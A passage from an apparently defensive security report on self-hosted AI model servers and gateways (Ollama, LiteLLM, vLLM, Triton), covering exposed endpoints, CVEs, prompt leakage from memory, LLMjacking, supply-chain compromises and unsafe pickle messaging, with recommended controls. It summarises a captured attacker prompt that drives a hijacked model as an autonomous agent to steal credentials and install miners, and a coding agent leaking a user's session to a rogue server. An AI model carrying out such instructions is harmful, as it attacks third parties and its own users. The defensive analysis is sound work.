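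Censys then sent two harmless questions to the remaining servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have been too slow, so 1,500 is a minimum for the number of servers a stranger could use for free.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found 32,723 publicly reachable Ollama endpoints on 4 July 2026. Cyera had put the number at about 300,000 two months earlier. The published counts differ mainly because they measure different things:

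| Source | Date or period | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo | October 2024 | about 10,000 | internet addresses running Ollama |
| Censys | one day, September 2025 | 21,100 | hosts running Ollama |
| Censys | the same day | 10,600 | the same, without likely honeypots |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | hosts seen at least once |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 4 July 2026 | 32,723 | endpoints in one snapshot |
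| Cyera | May 2026 | about 300,000 | "exposed" servers, method not given |

Censys found over a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than the default, 11434, so a scan of that port alone would miss them.

Cyera's figure is the hardest to accept. Some owners may have closed their servers after its warning, but probably not nine in ten within two months. It might be a running total like SentinelLABS's, but Cyera doesn't explain the figure. The Hacker News went further and wrote that the flaw Cyera had found "likely impacts" over 300,000 servers, although some must already have been running a fixed version.

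SentinelLABS's core of 23,000 also needs some caution, because SentinelLABS does not mention removing honeypots. Honeypots are usually online all the time, so they would tend to end up in the core. Even so, the one-day counts leave little doubt that at least ten thousand real servers have been open at once.

### CVE-2026-7482 and what a model server remembers

The flaw Cyera found was in the endpoint that builds a model from an uploaded file. While building the model, Ollama can quantise the weights, which means storing them less precisely to save memory. The uploaded file includes a figure for the amount of data it contains, and versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 did not check this figure. If it was too high, Ollama read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory and saved the contents as part of the new model. A caller could then retrieve that model through the upload endpoint.

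According to NVD, the leaked memory could include API keys, environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts, often including passwords), the developers' standing instructions to the model, and other users' conversations. Cyera says that people who connect Ollama to coding assistants also send it the contents of their files. Cyera scores the flaw 9.1 out of 10, while NVD's entry lists a score of 8.8 from Echo, the company that filed the entry.

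Following the maintainers' 2024 advice would have prevented the leak, but a container would not have, because the data was inside it. The attack needed two management endpoints that the insurer's allow-list rejects, so an outsider limited to the conversation endpoint could not have carried it out. According to NVD's entry, those endpoints still had no authentication in 2026.

Ibrahim and colleagues examined how much prompt text a model server could leak by putting a unique random string in each prompt and searching the server's memory afterwards. Each prompt left 13 or 14 readable copies after the answer was finished. When twelve users took turns on one server, the researchers could still recover text from eleven of them at the end. Server software copies a prompt several times while preparing it for the model, then releases the memory without erasing it. Clearing some of this memory cut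 the number of copies from 110 to 78, but text from the same number of users remained.

This experiment explains why a leak like CVE-2026-7482 could include conversations that had already ended, although it did not test that vulnerability, which leaked only the memory next to one block of data. The same researchers ran more than 12 million tests on the code that reads model files and found no crashes and no malformed files that loaded. That result applies only to the software they tested, not to the separate step in which Ollama builds a new model.

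The researchers found some support for the idea that local models are private. Ollama left none of their test prompts in the disk files they searched and made no outside connections during 205 sessions. LM Studio, a similar program, kept prompts in a log until the researchers changed a setting.

A login would keep strangers out of a shared server, but it might not keep users out of each other's conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on llama.cpp, which Ollama is based on and which can require an API key. When the option to save conversations was on, a user with one valid key could restore a conversation saved by a user with a different key. The server authenticated each user but did not check whether the conversation belonged to them. The restore worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret.

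Users could also learn about each other's prompts from the server's response times. After llama.cpp processes the opening of a prompt, it stores the results and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. With Google's Gemma model, the first word of an answer took about 0.3 seconds when the opening was already stored and 3 seconds when it was not. A user at the insurance company could guess how a colleague's prompt began and test the guess by timing the reply. The difference was still clear over a real internet connection.

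*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates version 0.17.1, which fixed CVE-2026-7482, to 25 February, about ten weeks before Cyera announced the vulnerability on 5 May. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, but on Linux, which most servers use, the owner has to run the installer again. The Hacker News reported in May that the Windows version did not verify that an update was genuine before installing it. An attacker would have needed control over the server that supplied the updates, but the recommended precaution was to turn automatic updates off.

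### Finding, using and reselling open servers

People who want free computing power can find open servers by scanning, as researchers do. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports that an Ollama honeypot recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, and another systematically catalogued which models were available where. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article on what appears to be the same cataloguing campaign, quotes an analyst who counted 80,000 requests and concluded that the scanners were building target lists.

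LLMjacking is security firms' term for using somebody else's access to a model. Sysdig describes an attacker who found an open Ollama server, checked that it answered, and connected a tool for breaking into other systems. The tool made hundreds of requests to the model for each attack. A commercial provider would have billed for these requests and might have closed the account, but an open Ollama server has no charges or quotas. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs used honeypots imitating Ollama and the gateway program LiteLLM to catch three operators doing similar things. Two were running automated tools for testing and attacking systems, and the third was running a coding agent.

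In the summer of 2026, Symantec captured the instructions for a more ambitious agent. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the operators sent their complete prompt to a honeypot they mistook for an unprotected model. The prompt directed the model to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The honeypot did not carry out the instructions, so the prompt shows what the operators wanted but not how often they succeeded.

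The operators' prompt came with about 74 tools, such as programs for scanning the internet. The model chooses a tool and the operators' own software runs it, so all they need from the victim is a model that can plan. SentinelLABS also found that over 48 per cent of the hosts it observed advertised support for tools, which it considers the most serious risk when the server is also open. A host can advertise this support even if its owner has connected no tools, but the support still makes the server more useful to someone who brings their own.

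Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. Scans and failed attempts take little effort, so this count is better evidence of how quickly an open server attracts attention than of how many owners have lost money.

Some of the people who find open servers sell access to them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that offered access to hijacked AI systems through a commercial marketplace. Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel did the research, recorded 35,000 attack sessions from several groups of attackers on its honeypots in 40 days. Resale gives people a reason to look for servers they have no use for themselves, and it makes those servers available to buyers who don't know how to find them.

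An allow-list does little against this, because the buyers use the inference endpoint that it leaves open. A login at the proxy would stop callers who have no key. To guard against stolen keys, the operator also needs a spending limit on each key, which gateways such as LiteLLM provide.

People who use the resold or "free" servers also take a risk. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reproduces a 31 August report from the SANS Internet Storm Center about a honeypot that somebody had added to a service offering free models. A real user then connected a coding agent to the honeypot, and the agent sent it the session history, the names of the user's working folders, file system output and a list of the tools on the user's machine. The honeypot's operators did not try to run any of those tools, but a criminal running the same server could have sent back instructions for the agent to carry out.

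## LiteLLM: an API gateway and the credentials it stores

LiteLLM is an open-source API gateway that lets applications use models from more than a hundred providers through one interface. It can also sit in front of a company's own model servers and add the login, permissions and spending limits that Ollama lacks. It needs the keys to everything behind it, and those keys attract attackers. Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* reports that the security company Hunt.io counted more than 33,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet in March 2026.

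### One request through the gateway

A company with a gateway can give each team or application a virtual key, which works only at the gateway, instead of the keys that model providers issue. The gateway looks up the virtual key in a database, checks whether the request is allowed and, if it is, forwards it with the real provider key. An administrator manages the gateway with a master key. Penligent, a security vendor, lists other jobs an AI gateway may do, such as recording prompts and answers, screening them, and passing requests to outside tools.

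Suppose the insurance company's claims application sends some letters to a commercial model that costs $5 per million tokens. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A letter and its summary come to 4,000 tokens, or two cents. The gateway checks the request against the settings of the application's virtual key:

| Check | Setting on the key | This request |
|---|---|---|
| Valid key | issued to the claims team | key matches |
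| Permitted models | two models | asks for one of them |
| Rate limit | 100,000 tokens a minute | 12,000 used so far this minute |
| Budget | $40 a day | $21.50 spent so far today |

The request passes, so the gateway forwards it, counts the tokens in the answer, and raises the day's recorded spending to $21.52. It also logs the key, the model and the cost. When several departments share one AI agent, LiteLLM can track who started each request and apply their department's permissions and budget.

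These checks sometimes block permitted callers. On 23 February 2026, keys restricted to Anthropic's models could not use a newly added Anthropic model for about three hours because the gateway's list of those models was out of date. LiteLLM classed the incident as high severity, but it gave nobody extra access, which would have been a worse failure for an access check.

### What a leaked virtual key costs

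Suppose an engineer accidentally publishes the claims application's key. A stranger using it at the full rate can send 25 letters a minute, which costs 50 cents. He could spend $720 a day if only the rate limit applied, but the daily budget runs out after 80 minutes. If the company takes ten days to notice, the key can cost it at most $400 instead of $7,200.

But the clerks depend on the same $40, so once the stranger has spent it, the gateway also rejects the clerks' requests until the next day. The budget has turned a denial-of-wallet attack into a denial-of-tokens attack, which costs less and is harder to overlook. Teams with their own keys and budgets can carry on working.

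A tight budget can also cut off a team that has done nothing wrong. In July 2026, a bug in LiteLLM stopped Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from reusing stored prompts on Amazon's Bedrock service, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. If the claims application normally spent $30 a day, doubling that would exhaust its budget two-thirds of the way through the day.

A leaked provider key would be much worse because it works without the gateway. The thief would avoid the gateway's budget, permitted-model check and logs, and would be restricted only by the provider's own limits on the account.

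### The credentials in one place

The gateway has to keep the provider keys where it can use them. According to Microsoft, it may also hold or retrieve the master key, the records of virtual keys, and its database connection string, which usually contains the database password. If the gateway has a cloud login that can read the storage holding the model weights, an intruder can use that login to copy them.

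Logs can also store secrets. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that its spending logs and performance traces could include callers' API keys in plain text when a guardrail, a custom check on prompts or answers, returned the whole request. Anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could have read the keys. LiteLLM has also seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub login token in a response, so a company that logs complete responses may be logging its developers' credentials too.

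Centralising requests can also make every application fail at once. In April 2026, when some customers' databases stopped responding, the gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds while trying to reconnect. Kubernetes treated it as failed and shut it down, which turned a brief database fault into a full outage. Applications that called providers directly with their own keys would have been unaffected.

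### Three flaws in the gateway's access checks

In 2026 attackers could get past LiteLLM's access checks in several ways. Three of the flaws show how differently a login can fail:

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | a network connection | data in the gateway's database | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | any valid virtual key | commands run on the gateway's machine | 1.83.7 |
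| CVE-2026-48710 | a network connection and a vulnerable configuration | management endpoints without a key | 1.84.0 |

CVE-2026-42208 was a SQL injection flaw in the code that checked keys. The gateway inserted the key a caller sent into the text of a database query, so a caller could send part of a query instead of a key and change what the database did. The attacker didn't need to log in, because the gateway ran the query while it was still checking the key. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker could read the database and might have been able to alter it. Dholakia and Jaffer write in *Security Update* that the practical effect depended on network exposure, the database account's permissions and the data stored there. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 8 May and gave agencies three days to act.

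Attackers could reach the flaw only through the gateway's error handling. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could close that route by turning off error logs (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-391*, 2026), but this left them with fewer records to consult if something went wrong.

CVE-2026-42271 was an authorisation flaw in LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Two endpoints let users test an MCP server before saving its settings, which could include a command to start the server. The gateway ran that command with its own privileges. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* records that the endpoints required a valid key but did not check the caller's role. Anyone with the claims application's key, which was issued for summarising letters, could therefore have taken over the gateway. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score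 of 8.7, compared with 9.3 for the database flaw.

In an April notice about the same endpoints, LiteLLM stressed that an attacker needed a valid key to exploit them. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses, could remove that protection. A false name in the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site the caller wants, could make the gateway skip its key check for management endpoints. LiteLLM says this was possible only in deployments that met three conditions. On a gateway with both flaws, an attacker could run commands without a key.

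Administrators can miss this kind of combination when they consider each flaw's severity score separately. An administrator who put off fixing the command flaw because only employees had keys was relying on a login that was also flawed. The database flaw may have given attackers another way to reach the command flaw, since versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had both and NIST says reading the database could lead to unauthorised access to the gateway.

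LiteLLM also fixed an authentication bypass in a login method that is off by default. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes another, CVE-2026-59822, in how the gateway handles logins passed on from other services. The security company Wiz used honeypots to study attacks on LiteLLM. So many flaws have come to light partly because LiteLLM hired auditors after March and started paying researchers for reports. These flaws are still a strong reason to keep management endpoints off the internet, even on a gateway with a login.

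### Tampered packages

In 2026, attackers twice put malicious code into LiteLLM itself through PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. They did not have to get past any customer's login.

In March, the attackers first compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Techzine reports that the altered scanner could read the memory of the machine that built LiteLLM's releases, and that the attackers stole the PyPI publishing token from it. On 24 March they published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected environment variables, cloud logins and database passwords. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says at least two hours.

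The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, because its build instructions named exact versions of the packages it used. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock later examined a 153-gigabyte archive from the theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The number of domains shows how widely the stolen data was spread, but not how many companies the attackers later broke into.

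According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, LiteLLM then tightened its release process by signing its container images and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. On 21 October, attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through that process.

Early reports, based on LiteLLM's first statements, said that the attackers had probably used a recently patched vulnerability to enter an internal gateway and had found GitHub tokens in its logs. LiteLLM corrected this two days later. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a key that the company had published by mistake and never cancelled. They work for LiteLLM, so theirs is a first-hand account but not an independent one. They describe these steps:

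- On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a file containing the master key of an internal system for running AI agents to a public GitHub repository. The team soon overwrote the file and listed the key for cancellation, but did not cancel it.
- On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. There he took a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of the company's account and gave him control of all its repositories.
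- With that access he ran automated jobs that exposed further secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. In other internal systems he looked mainly for keys to model providers.
- He failed to get approval for a change to the release process, so he used the owner's token to remove the restriction. He then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The agent system needed only to propose code changes, so a token limited to that task would have kept the attacker from controlling every repository. Requiring two people's approval also failed, because one intruder held both tokens. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop earlier that week to speed up bug fixes. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

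LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers can no longer steal one. However, the October attacker did not need to steal the key, because he controlled the signing process.

The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and container images with tags such as "latest" delivered the same code until 14:20. Customers who had specified an earlier version number kept a clean copy. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, so a company could be affected without running the gateway.

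Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. He writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but this doesn't follow from the count, since automated build systems can download the same package many times. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM usually gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in the 104 minutes that the malicious version was available. On those figures, about one download in five was of that version, and many of the others were presumably requests for a specific older one.

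Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz connected this with LLMjacking. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### Microsoft's three intrusions

In August 2026 Microsoft described break-ins at three installations of AI software: a LiteLLM gateway; RAGFlow, which finds passages in a company's documents for a model to use; and Kestra, which runs sequences of automated tasks. Microsoft traced each break-in in enough detail to see which defences mattered, though three cases are too few to show how common such break-ins are.

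Microsoft believes the LiteLLM attackers probably combined the command flaw with the Starlette bypass. Their code first read the gateway's environment variables. It picked out provider keys, the master key, passwords and the database connection string, and sent them to the attackers. If one method of sending failed, it tried another.

The intruders then installed a cryptocurrency miner and removed competing ones. They used the stolen connection string to copy the gateway's tables of models and virtual keys. They also added their own login key so they could return. Rotating the provider keys would have protected the company's accounts with its model providers, but the intruders would still have had access to the machine.

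The intruders first made the RAGFlow server fetch a web address they had chosen. Several days later, they were running code in its container. Microsoft has low confidence about which vulnerability, if any, let them do this. The intruders inserted a program that ran whenever RAGFlow started and copied any provider key users entered from then on.

If the company responded to a suspected theft in the usual way, by replacing its OpenAI key, and typed the new key into the infected RAGFlow, the intruders would receive that one too. The company would have to clean or rebuild the installation before replacing its keys. Microsoft found no miner here, so high processor use would not have warned the owner.

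The Kestra intruders probably used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login. Brandefense (2026) reports that the flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. Kestra is designed to run tasks its users define, as Ray is with jobs, so the intruders could submit a workflow that ran their commands. They explored the other containers on the machine, started a miner, and later saved collected data in Kestra's storage.

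### What running in a container did not prevent

Companies often pass secrets to containers as environment variables, which keeps passwords out of the image and lets the same image serve for testing and production. But inside the container, Linux makes each program's environment available as a file. The gateway is often process number one, so an intruder knows which file to read. Isolation stops other containers from reading that file, but the LiteLLM intruders were running commands as the gateway itself, so they could read it.

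The Kestra installation was not even isolated from neighbouring containers, because someone had mounted the Docker socket inside its container. Programs use this socket file to send commands to Docker's background service, and a workflow tool may need it to start a fresh container for each task. The intruders used the socket to read the other containers' settings, including their environment variables. Docker allows this by design, so they did not need to exploit a flaw in Docker or the kernel. They could have used the same access to take over the host.

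Isolation also appears to have been weak in the LiteLLM case. The intruders ran a command to load a kernel module that speeds up mining, and Docker's default settings do not let a container load kernel modules. If the command succeeded, as Microsoft's wording implies, either the gateway was running outside a container or someone had given the container extra privileges.

Containers could still have limited the damage. The RAGFlow intruders planted a login key inside the container, and Microsoft notes that the key's lasting usefulness depended on the container's privileges and on whether its files persisted. Replacing the container with a clean copy removes such changes unless the altered files are on storage that is kept after the container is deleted.

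### Which step each control would have interrupted

Microsoft recommends treating a gateway as a "Tier-0" secrets store, the category that companies reserve for systems whose loss would expose everything else. Its main recommendations correspond to particular steps in the intrusions:

| Recommended control | Step it would have interrupted |
|---|---|
| Install patches, require a login everywhere, and keep management interfaces off the internet | entry to the LiteLLM gateway and Kestra |
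| Keep provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables | the first search for keys in LiteLLM, and the reading of provider keys from other containers' settings in Kestra |
| Give each team a virtual key with a spending limit | heavy use of a stolen virtual key |
| Limit the gateway's database account and put the database on a private network | access to unrelated tables, and use of the stolen database login from elsewhere |
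| Block outgoing connections except to approved addresses | sending out secrets, downloading the miner and contacting the mining pool |
| Prevent programs from running in temporary folders | starting the downloaded miner in LiteLLM |
| Watch for changes to login keys and scheduled tasks | unnoticed preparations to return |

Some of these controls would only have slowed the intruders. A gateway must be able to retrieve provider keys from the secret store, so an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to request them too. Doing so takes more than reading one file, however, and the store can record the request. A private network would not have stopped the LiteLLM intruders from copying the key tables, because they connected from the gateway with its own login.

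The limit on outgoing connections would have interrupted the most steps, and it is practical for a gateway, which normally needs to contact only a few model providers and internal services. But it might not have stopped the Kestra intruders from collecting data, since they stored some of it in Kestra itself and could have retrieved it through the interface they had used to get in. Microsoft also advises watching for unexpected use of the Docker socket. A workflow tool that does not need the socket should not have access to it.

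### A gateway or a key in every application

Without a gateway, an insurance company with twelve applications and three model providers might have 36 provider keys, one for each application at each provider. With a gateway, it would have three provider keys and twelve virtual keys. Replacing a leaked provider key would mean changing one setting, and all requests would appear in one log. The company could also use that log to notice someone asking enough questions to copy its own model.

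The gateway's advantage against theft is less clear. Suppose the gateway and each of the twelve applications have a one-in-twenty chance of a break-in each year. Without a gateway, intruders would expose the provider keys of 0.6 applications a year on average. With one, they would break into the gateway once every twenty years on average and expose the access of all twelve applications, which also averages 0.6 a year. Intruders would still break into applications, but each break-in would expose only a virtual key with a budget.

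If the gateway is as likely to be broken into as the average application, it therefore adds small losses and combines the large ones into a single event. It reduces theft only if it is harder to break into. A company can make it so by patching it quickly and keeping it off the internet, which is easier for one program than for twelve. Hunt.io found thousands of gateways exposed to the internet, which suggests that many companies have not done this.

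A large company can also divide the risk by running separate gateways, for example one for claims and another for personnel, each with its own provider keys and database. An intruder in one would not automatically gain the other's credentials, although a tampered LiteLLM release could still affect both. For a company with one application and one provider, a gateway mostly adds another program to patch and another database to protect. If the provider offers spending limits, setting one on the account would cap the loss from a leaked key and require less maintenance.

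## vLLM and Triton: what an API key does not cover

A gateway such as LiteLLM forwards requests to a model server, which may have its own access check. vLLM, an open-source server for large language models, has an optional API key. Triton, NVIDIA's open-source server for many kinds of model, can require a shared secret for selected groups of functions. Security researchers have found ways around these checks in both programs, often through channels the developers intended only for the server's internal use.

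### Inside a large model server

Suppose the insurance company's claims model has grown too large for one GPU, so the company runs it on four with vLLM. The gateway sends a clerk's prompt to the server's web interface, the only part that outside programs need to reach. The scheduler then chooses which waiting requests to process next and batches them. Each GPU holds a share of the weights and has a worker process, which receives instructions from the scheduler and exchanges partial results with the other workers.

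Processes on the same machine can exchange data through shared memory, which more than one process can read and write. Workers on different machines use the network. An engine may send a large number of these messages for each answer, so developers have a reason to leave out checks that would slow the messages down.

As the model processes a prompt, it calculates two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, which it uses again for every later token. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. vLLM divides this cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) explains that the CPU mostly schedules work and moves data, while the GPU does the calculations. Most of the clerks' private data is therefore in GPU memory, where the KV cache holds one clerk's claim next to another's.

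### Which paths vLLM's key protects

An operator can set vLLM's key when starting the server. According to vLLM's security documentation, the server then requires it on paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`, but leaves many others on the same port open:

| Function | Path | Key required |
|---|---|---|
| Send a prompt in the usual format | `/v1/chat/completions` | yes |
| Load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour (off by default) | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | yes |
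| Send a prompt in the format of Amazon's SageMaker service | `/invocations` | no |
| Classify or score texts | `/classify`, `/score` | no |
| Pause the server or cancel requests in progress | `/pause`, `/abort_requests` | no |
| Update the model's weights, a function for reinforcement learning | `/update_weights` | no |
| Call the engine's internal functions (development mode only) | `/collective_rpc` | no |

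The most surprising entry is `/invocations`, which reaches the same model as the protected paths. If the office network can reach the insurer's server, an employee without a key can use the model there, and the gateway neither logs the request nor charges it to a budget. The employee could also send enough questions to train an imitation of the model. The documentation lists no equivalent of Ollama's upload endpoint, so copying the weights would require another flaw or a dangerous setting such as development mode.

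Even where vLLM requires the key, it does not separate roles. If the insurer turns on adapter loading, the key that lets the claims application send prompts also lets it load adapters that change how the model behaves. vLLM's developers advise operators to restrict adapter loading to administrators by other means.

vLLM's documentation lists `/inference/v1/generate` both as protected by the API key and as a way to bypass it. The second statement may be left over from an earlier version of the documentation, which described the key as covering only `/v1`. Operators can check by sending a request without a key to this endpoint on their own server.

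A firewall that opens only the web interface's port leaves the unprotected paths exposed, because they share that port with the protected ones. The developers tell operators not to rely on the key alone and recommend a proxy with an allow-list, like the one the insurer used with Ollama. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a guide for its own edition of vLLM, calls the key "basic protection" and suggests also encrypting the connection.

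The key has not always protected even the paths it covers. *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw that let callers use the API without the key from version 0.3.0 until it was fixed in 0.22.0, and gives it a severity score of 9.1. The flaw involved Starlette, the web framework also involved in the LiteLLM bypass. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) reports that the security company X41 found it while auditing the source code. A proxy that authenticated callers itself before forwarding their requests would have added a second barrier, unless it had the same flaw.

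### What a caller with a valid key can do

Some requests are dangerous even from a caller who has a key. vLLM can accept the web address of an image and download the image as input for the model. A malicious caller can instead give the address of an internal service, which the model server may be able to reach even if the caller cannot. One possible target is a cloud provider's metadata service, which can supply the server's own cloud credentials. If those credentials open the storage that holds the weights, the caller could steal the weights. Operators can give vLLM a list of permitted sites and configure it not to follow redirects to other sites.

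A caller can also ask for several alternative answers to the same prompt. vLLM allows up to 16,384 answers per request by default, so a gateway that counts only requests could let a caller generate thousands of answers with a single request. The developers suggest a limit such as 64 or 128 for public servers. A token budget at the gateway would also help, but only if the gateway can stop the request before the server has generated all the answers.

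### The network between workers

vLLM expects its workers to be on an isolated network. By default it doesn't encrypt the traffic between machines, which includes parts of the KV cache and thus data derived from users' prompts. For some of this traffic it relies on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, whose distributed functions accept connections from anywhere and omit authorisation for the sake of speed. PyTorch may open such a connection point on all of a machine's network addresses, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. An administrator who has carefully limited the address of the web interface can therefore still have an internal port open to the network.

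vLLM also has an optional second interface, gRPC, for programs on the same trusted network. It has no authentication or encryption, and a caller can use it to run the model or pause it. vLLM doesn't start this interface unless the operator asks for it.

When Ray schedules the workers, vLLM treats everyone who can run code on the Ray cluster as equally trusted. It copies the main process's environment variables to every worker, except those on a short list. If a company puts the token for downloading its private models only in the main process's environment, the workers receive it too. To prevent this, the operator can add the token's name to the list or keep the token out of the environment.

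### Why a message between workers could run code

To send an object such as a list of requests to another process, a program must convert it into bytes (serialisation), and the receiving program must rebuild the object from them (deserialisation). Some formats can describe only data. JSON, for example, has text, numbers, lists and a few other simple types, so a program that reads a JSON message gets only values, which it can check before using them.

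Python's pickle format can store almost any Python object, including ones that need special steps to rebuild. A pickled message contains instructions for those steps, and an instruction can call a function with arguments that the sender supplies. A malicious sender can choose a function that runs a command on the receiving machine. The receiver can't protect itself by inspecting the finished object, because the command runs while pickle is still building it.

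This is acceptable when both processes belong to the same program and nobody else can send messages to either. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, by Avi Lumelsky, describes several model servers in which it was not safe. They used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between processes, whose Python convenience function receives and unpickles a message in one step. The servers did not check who had sent the message, and their channels could be open to the network. A message sent straight to such a channel bypasses the web interface, so an API key there does not block it.

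Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code between some of these projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both. The Hacker News' *Researchers find serious AI bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's flaw, but the copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM. Developers at Meta and NVIDIA may have chosen the same function independently, since it was convenient and, according to Oligo, its documentation rarely warned of the danger.

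Copying makes this kind of flaw hard to remove. When the first project corrects its code, the copies do not change, and their maintainers may not know that the correction concerns them. A scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of vLLM will not report an SGLang installation that contains the same lines. Each project therefore needed its own repair, and they chose different ones:

| Project | Response by November 2025, according to Oligo |
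|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | made a new engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | added a check on the sender in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | no fix |

NVIDIA's check uses an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret shared with the receiver. Outsiders cannot produce a valid code without the secret, which keeps them off the channel. However, the check does not make a pickled object safe to open, so an intruder who has taken the secret from one worker may still be able to attack the others. The change to JSON protects against both outsiders and intruders who have the secret, as long as the program handles the values sensibly.

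Oligo showed working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any by criminals. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ channels exposed to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable AI systems. The Hacker News lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Either could be fair, depending on who can reach the channel.

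A container helps here if the operator publishes only the web interface's port, because outsiders then have no direct route to the internal channels. But a server spread over several machines has to open those channels between them, so the operator must again rely on the network for protection. Unsafe objects can also come from the disk, because vLLM still loads files from its cache folders without verifying them, and some of the formats can run code. Its developers therefore tell operators to treat those folders as carefully as the program itself.

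### The Triton vulnerability chain

Triton serves models from many machine-learning frameworks by passing each request to a backend, a component that runs models of one type. The Python backend runs models written in Python, and several other backends depend on it. The Python backend has two processes that communicate through shared memory. One handles requests, and the other loads and runs the model's code.

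Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws in Triton that an attacker could combine to take over the server without logging in. An error message revealed the name of the backend's private memory area. Triton lets clients name a shared memory area for their own inputs and outputs, but it did not check whether that area was private. The attacker could therefore use this feature to read and alter the backend's internal data, which could lead to control of the server. Wiz did not publish how to carry out this last step.

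A leaked name would have done little harm if Triton had checked who was allowed to use the memory. Its developers had in effect treated the name as a password, even though names often appear in error messages and logs.

According to Wiz, a successful attacker could steal the models, read the data they were processing, change their answers, and go on to attack other systems on the network. Model theft by this route is plausible, but Wiz reported no cases of it. Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025) quotes Nir Ohfeld, one of the researchers, as saying there was no evidence of attacks at the time. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), the record for the main flaw, includes the same assessment from CISA on 6 August, only two days after the flaws became public. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 and rates the attack as complex.

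Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, 81 days later, on 4 August. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) shows that the update also corrected several errors in how Triton handled the size of requests and data, some of which could let an attacker run code. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* counts more than a dozen vulnerabilities in total. One of the others came from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports that this flaw was in Triton's internal messaging, could be exploited without a login and, combined with other flaws, let an attacker run code as root.

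After the update, NVIDIA's September *Security Bulletin* (2025) described another shared-memory flaw. An attacker who identified the Python backend's memory area could corrupt it and stop the server. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists the fix in version 25.08.

### How NVIDIA expects operators to protect Triton

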